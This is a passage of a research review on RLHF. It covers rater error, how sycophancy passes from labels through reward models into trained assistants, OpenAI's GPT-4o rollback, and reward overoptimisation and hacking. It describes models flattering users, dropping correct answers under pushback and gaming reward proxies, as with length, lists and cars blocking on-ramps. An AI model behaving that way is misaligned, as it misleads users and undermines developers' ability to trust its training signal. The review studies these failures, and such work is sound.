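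The way an answer is presented also affects how people judge it, though sometimes only slightly. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people saw chatbot answers with different indicators of confidence. The level of confidence significantly affected how accurate they thought the answers were, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings. Such a small effect can still matter in training if it pushes most raters the same way.

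These studies differ too much to give a single error rate for raters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Someone reviewing code they will have to maintain may check it more carefully than a participant in an experiment would, or may be too busy to check it at all.

### Giving raters better information

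How much an AI assistant helps raters depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their fact-checker as an assistant. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of them.

Raters did best when they were shown only search results and quotations from sources. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checking assistant's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

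The best system accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where the AI was confident. It sent the rest to people who had seen the evidence and used their majority verdict. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so it made nearly a third fewer errors.

But the benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and scored 82.7% across the whole set without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. So developers would need to keep measuring whether an assistant still helps.

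Other studies suggest that giving people evidence is safer than giving them a recommendation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared a conventional AI explanation with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options instead of recommending one. Participants had to identify which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but close, people with evaluative assistance chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited passages from court documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 points and reduced their time by 24% to 34%.

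The largest gain came from the specialists in *DeepFact*. After judging the claims alone, they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI agents, one after another. Their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The results for one round of review show where such gains come from:

| Before the review | Share of claims | Expert's verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
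| Expert wrong, agent right | 28.0% | Right in four cases out of five |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 16.1% | Still right in about five cases out of six |
| Both right | 44.8% | Always right |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | Always wrong |

The experts usually recognised which side had the better evidence, and the experts and the agent together did better than either alone. But when both were wrong, the review never corrected the mistake. The experts also saw the same claims several times, and the reviews added about 50% to the time they had originally spent. Huang and colleagues did not include a group that rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

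Experts who review an AI's judgments can miss most of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they objected, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

The evidence on AI critiques is mixed too. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier work, CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in other models' output, did better than individual people. But people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also report that debates, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, have helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In their own test, a short debate neither improved nor reduced raters' accuracy.

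Some tasks need more knowledge than any one expert has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the fact that a specialist who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule one out. A cardiologist, for example, might know only that a patient's problem isn't the heart. Suppose each question has K options and experts rule out one wrong option at random. A wrong answer from the AI then matches the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

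accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the AI's answers that experts rule out.

Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one wrong option, with each wrong option equally likely to be picked. Experts will then rule out about a third of the AI's wrong answers, so if they rule out 10% of all its answers, its accuracy is about 70%. This method can measure the accuracy of a system that no single expert could assess. But in practice, experts may find some wrong options easier to exclude than others, which would bias the estimate.

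All of these forms of help let raters distinguish outputs that would otherwise look the same to them. In Lang and colleagues' terms, they bring the apparent return closer to the true return. But most of the studies measured this on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy in training changes in response to the labels. The policy would still earn reward for any error that assisted raters overlook, so such errors could become more common as training continues. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested AI assistance on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

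## How does a bias in ratings become a bias in the model?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Researchers have traced it further than any other rater bias, from the labels through the reward model to the behaviour of released systems. Some of it may come from raters who can't spot a false claim, like the judges in the last section. But raters may also prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief.

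In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The companies had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the raters' labels.

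### What the labels favour

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the score gap is a weighted sum of these features:

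P(rater picks A over B) = σ(sum over features of weight × difference),

where the difference is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal.

This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, all else equal.

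In a separate test, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers, which endorsed the misconception, with answers that corrected it. Crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging answers to someone else's prompt and couldn't look anything up. Some may have found the sycophantic answer persuasive, and others may have shared the misconception. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than an explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

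But agreement is often the right response, such as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They did this for HH-RLHF, for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between chatbots, and for Community Alignment, where raters from five countries compare answers chosen to reflect diverse values.

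| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was true. The datasets differed most on claims that needed correction. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether and how strongly raters prefer agreement therefore depends on who they are, what they read and what instructions they receive.

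A language model did the grading, but it matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But they point out that labels can mislead a reward model even when raters are right to favour agreement. If most users in a dataset make true claims, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

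### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much any trait of a model's answers changes in training. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(η × reward). Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Then

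change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, exp(η × r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(η × r), and both Z and the covariance are calculated over the base policy's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(η × r) than correcting ones. Training then makes agreement more common.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula can be rewritten in terms of odds:

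odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average of exp(η × r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. At η = 1, training multiplies them by e, or about 2.7, which gives odds of 1.16 and an agreement rate of 54%. The table also shows the result for a base policy that agrees only 1% of the time.

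| Optimisation pressure | Base policy agrees 30% of the time | Base policy agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 54% | 3% |
| η = 2 | 76% | 7% |
| η = 5 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears if the base policy is confident enough to correct the user nearly every time. The right-hand column supports this at low optimisation pressure but not at η = 5. How hard the developer optimises determines whether a well-informed base policy prevents the problem or only delays it.

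The gap in reward can be smaller than one point. When two answers in HH-RLHF differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters preferred the one that agreed more in 59% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.35. If a reward model applied that gap to false claims, agreement with them would rise from 30% to 38% at η = 1 and to 72% at η = 5. These estimates are only rough, because the 59% covers both true and false claims.

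The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, then

change in the rate of agreement = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking of the answers, not the size of the gaps between their scores. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, however slightly, best-of-n returns a correction only when all n draws are corrections. If 30% of single draws agree, agreement rises to 51% at n = 2 and 76% at n = 4.

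### When the average is enough

At low pressure, exp(η × r) is close to 1 + η × r, so the covariance formula reduces to a comparison of averages. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers, and less common if their average is lower. This is the mean-gap condition, and it is easy to check by averaging the scores of a sample of each kind of answer.

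At higher pressure, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues give a general example. For a numerical one, suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are superb and score 5. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.05. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at η = 0.5, but then falls to 32% at η = 1 and 1% at η = 2, because the policy has learned to produce the superb corrections. If the rare superb answers were agreeing ones instead, high pressure would increase agreement.

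### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The mean gap comes from the labels, and only some labels contribute directly. A comparison between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, doesn't pit agreement against correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a statistic on mixed pairs, each made up of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer from the base policy:

B = average over mixed pairs of log-odds(raters prefer the agreeing answer).

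If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and labels are unlimited, the log-odds for each pair equal that pair's score gap, so B equals the mean gap. A developer could then estimate the direction of drift from the labels before training anything.

It might seem enough to ask whether raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. It isn't, because log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But each mild win adds only 0.41 to the average, while each crushing defeat subtracts 4.6, so

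B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

A negative mean gap determines the direction of change only at low pressure. In this example, agreement falls very slightly while η is below about 0.1, then rises from 30% to 37% by η = 1 and to about 75% by η = 5. Training drops the few grovelling answers and produces more of the tactful ones, which scored higher than the corrections from the start. A developer who checked only the averages would have expected agreement to fall.

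If raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, B and the mean gap can have different signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 and the fitted gap is −0.07. They also prove a safety margin. If all the choice rates, actual and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, then

mean gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)).

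With rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the margin is 0.22. If raters preferred the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair, that would guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement.

Another conjecture is that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. That person may share a misconception in the prompt, whereas an independent rater often won't. Nobody has tested this by collecting both kinds of label for the same prompts, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

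### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for reward gaps in three public reward models. They used factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then compared the average scores. The answers meant to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar across the three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

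They split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, then applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n increased, the model agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the 30% to 40% figure. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and a reward model might just give higher scores to an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained a clear falsehood. In one of the three that the paper shows in detail, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small by commercial standards.

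On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favoured correction. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results. When they applied best-of-n sampling to an earlier Claude model with the Claude 2 preference model, some forms of sycophancy decreased. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes became more common. A reward model can penalise sycophancy on most prompts and still encourage it on many others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and on the base policy.

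Small changes in a test can also greatly alter measured sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models gave in more often when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. The early objections always named an alternative answer, but some of the later ones didn't. Naming an answer was enough to raise the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 points, depending on the model and task. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five cases. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, but using the same prompts to compare a model before and after training avoids this problem.

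Human ratings do not account for all sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

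### A penalty on agreement

If the reward model favours agreement with false claims, a developer could subtract something from the score of every answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest deduction that stops training from making agreement more common:

λ = (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative.

In the 30% example, λ is 1 point at every η. The deduction exactly cancels the advantage, so the trained policy agrees 30% of the time, as the base policy did. Of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The deduction changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the proportions within each group, so the policy keeps whatever else it has learned about writing a good correction.

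The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. A base policy that endorses a false claim 30% of the time will still do so after training, and lowering that rate requires a larger penalty. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds agreement steady on average. The model would then become more sycophantic on some prompts and less on others.

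A developer would also need two detectors, one for agreement and one for false claims. If the false-claim detector is unreliable, the model will be penalized for agreeing with users who are right, and it may learn to quibble. If the agreement detector is unreliable, the model can learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out an objection. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but do not test it in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

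### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

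The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In some cases the company saw ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

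Some invented numbers show how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives corrections a 1-point advantage, while user feedback gives agreement a 2-point advantage. With weights of 80% and 20%, corrections score 0.4 points higher overall, and training at η = 5 reduces agreement from 30% to 5%. With weights of 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%. Only the weights differ between the two cases. The developer may have had good reasons to add user feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

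OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". The trial was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had been used in training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial.

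In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. The episode is the clearest public example of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the feedback signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that signal.

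### Do people want to be flattered?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of what users have done. Across 11 models, the paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, based on a chart that labels the difference as 48. On posts to a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, against 0% for the readers, a baseline from which no relative increase can be calculated.

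These rates include only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave to about 29% of the general requests, so the 87% does not mean that models endorsed nearly everything. The 0% also reflects how the researchers chose the posts. It is still striking that models sided with the writer in half of them, since the writers had asked strangers whether they had behaved badly and had been told that they had.

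The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer would train on quality ratings like these, so the raters would have rewarded advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

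Other evidence suggests that the attraction of sycophantic AI persists. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People normally prefer advice from close friends and family to advice from AI. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, mainly because people felt that the chatbot understood them.

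Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial view.

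Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected people to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this convergence, but it didn't leave people significantly further apart than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful from the arguments and allowed for the flattery. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate.

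Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less likely to choose it again, although the evidence for the last effect is weak (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. People may like agreement up to a point and find it cloying beyond that. The topic probably matters too. Someone deciding how to split an investment wants to get it right, so a counterargument is useful. Someone describing a quarrel may mostly want to hear that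 it wasn't their fault, and the other person isn't there to object.

If ratings do peak in this way, training on them would move models towards the level of agreement that people rate most highly, rather than making them endlessly more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to that level. It is not necessarily the level that serves people best. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the chatbot that people rated more highly approved of their actions about as often as commercial models do.

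## Does a higher reward score mean a better result?

Agreement is only one of many things that can raise a reward score without making an answer better. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward score can come apart from the goal in three places:

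1. The reward model may mispredict which answers raters choose.
2. Raters' choices may differ from what the designers intended, for example because of sycophancy or faults that raters can't see.
3. The reward model may be accurate on the answers that raters compared but wrong about the answers that the trained policy gives.

Developers can check how well a reward model predicts raters' choices by testing it on comparisons they held back from its training. This test is a much less reliable guide to how accurately the model will score the trained policy's answers, because training the policy favours answers with unusually high scores. Some of those answers are very good, but the reward model overrates others.

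Random errors alone would waste some of the effort but do no harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves:

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, however strongly the developer optimizes the score. Quality falls only if the errors follow a pattern that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

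A reward model's errors can also be too rare to notice before training. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers is worthless, but the reward model scores it 3 points higher than the rest. Only about one comparison in 5,000 includes such an answer, so the error hardly affects accuracy on held-out data. Training multiplies the odds of these answers by exp(3η), so they make up 0.2% of the policy's output at η = 1, 45% at η = 3 and 99.7% at η = 5.

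### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring this effect precisely would have required a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

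The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Then

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It is back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The table shows the curve for invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

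| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 answers is barely better than picking the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

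Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d × (a − b × log d), which peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It also moved the policy much further from the base for the same gain. A KL limit that suits best-of-n may therefore be far too strict for reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels helped, but making four training passes over the same labels didn't. A larger policy gained less from training because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

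This experiment is four years old and simpler than real training. It treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which they thought the models of 2022 were not.

The problem also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. Win rates again rose and then fell as the trained models moved further from the base model. With looser KL limits, the models often performed best after only a quarter of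 the training data.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. This is compatible with the finding that policy size makes little difference, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger reward model too, and larger reward models are harder to exploit.

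### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Experiments show that quality can fall as the reward score rises, and several theoretical results show when it must, might or can't. The theoretical conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which policies training could produce and what the errors in the reward score look like.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In one of their examples, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy always cleans the same set of rooms, this proxy is not hackable, because it never ranks one set above another that the owner prefers.

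The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 under both the owner's reward and the proxy. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 1 under the owner's reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Language models choose their words at random, so they resemble the robot that can act at random.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. If the two rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. These two can be mixed by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Suppose that under the proxy, another policy is as good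 as a mixture with a 60% chance of following the best policy, but under the true reward it is only as good as a mixture with a 40% chance. The proxy then ranks this policy above a 50% mixture and the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid such conflicts, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies the same way.

A KL limit doesn't avoid this result, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction. But the theorem's definition of hackability counts every possible conflict between the proxy and the true reward, however unlikely it is to arise in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

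*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more forgiving definition of reward hacking, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hacked only if optimising it makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed makes self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway goes faster while everyone else waits indefinitely.

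Their definition leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is another measure of distance from the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of (new probability / base probability) − 1. For best-of-n sampling, it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the best of 4 answers is guaranteed to be at least 0.44 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 16 at least 0.19. The best of 32 is not guaranteed to be better than average. The true result could still be good, but a correlation measured on the base policy's answers is not enough to show that. The 2026 paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the same framework.

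Laidlaw and colleagues argue for limiting χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, because χ² puts a much heavier penalty on outputs that the base policy almost never produces. In their language model experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a limit lowered the score to 9.16. At their best settings, training with a KL limit gave 16.81 and training with a χ² limit gave 16.94. Having a limit therefore mattered far more than which one was used, since the two differed by only 0.13 and results under the KL limit varied by about 0.27 between runs.

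The choice of what to limit mattered more in tasks with many steps, where slightly different actions can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, limiting how far the resulting situations could differ from those under the base policy cut the losses by about a third, while limiting how far each action could differ did not improve on the base policy. Developers who train agents may need to limit differences in the resulting situations.

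### Rare but enormous errors

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true value plus error, and ask how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

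For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy could produce one of these outputs once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behave like the base policy. Its average reward would rise by about a point or more, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.006. If it instead produced an output with an error above a million once in every million answers, its average reward would again rise by about a point or more, with even less divergence. The policy would be no more useful than before, since nearly all its answers would be unchanged. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), either of these changes would produce a KL divergence of about 1.

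Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward score are heavy-tailed, some policies within any KL limit earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base policy. The proof does not show that training will find these policies. They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, then loosening the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit.

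The scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors in these scores are probably light-tailed too.

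The independence assumption is less plausible, because reward models make systematic mistakes about particular kinds of answer. The encouraging theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary RLHF. Other sources of reward could also have heavier tails, but a developer can prevent this by capping the reward.

### Lists, length and a spoon behind the head

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared human raters' preferences with the behavior of policies trained on them. In a dataset of chatbot answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training, the policy used lists in about 50% of its answers. Simply counting lists in the preferred and rejected answers would not have revealed this bias.

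Raters did prefer slightly longer summaries, and training doubled the average summary length. It also doubled the length of the longest sequence of characters the summaries shared with the original post. When the reward model was trained to detect factual errors, the policy instead wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, and so made fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

Correcting for length alone may not do much to prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and quality still rose and then fell. They suspect the penalty might even make overoptimisation worse. Small models relied on length more than large ones, which suggests that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

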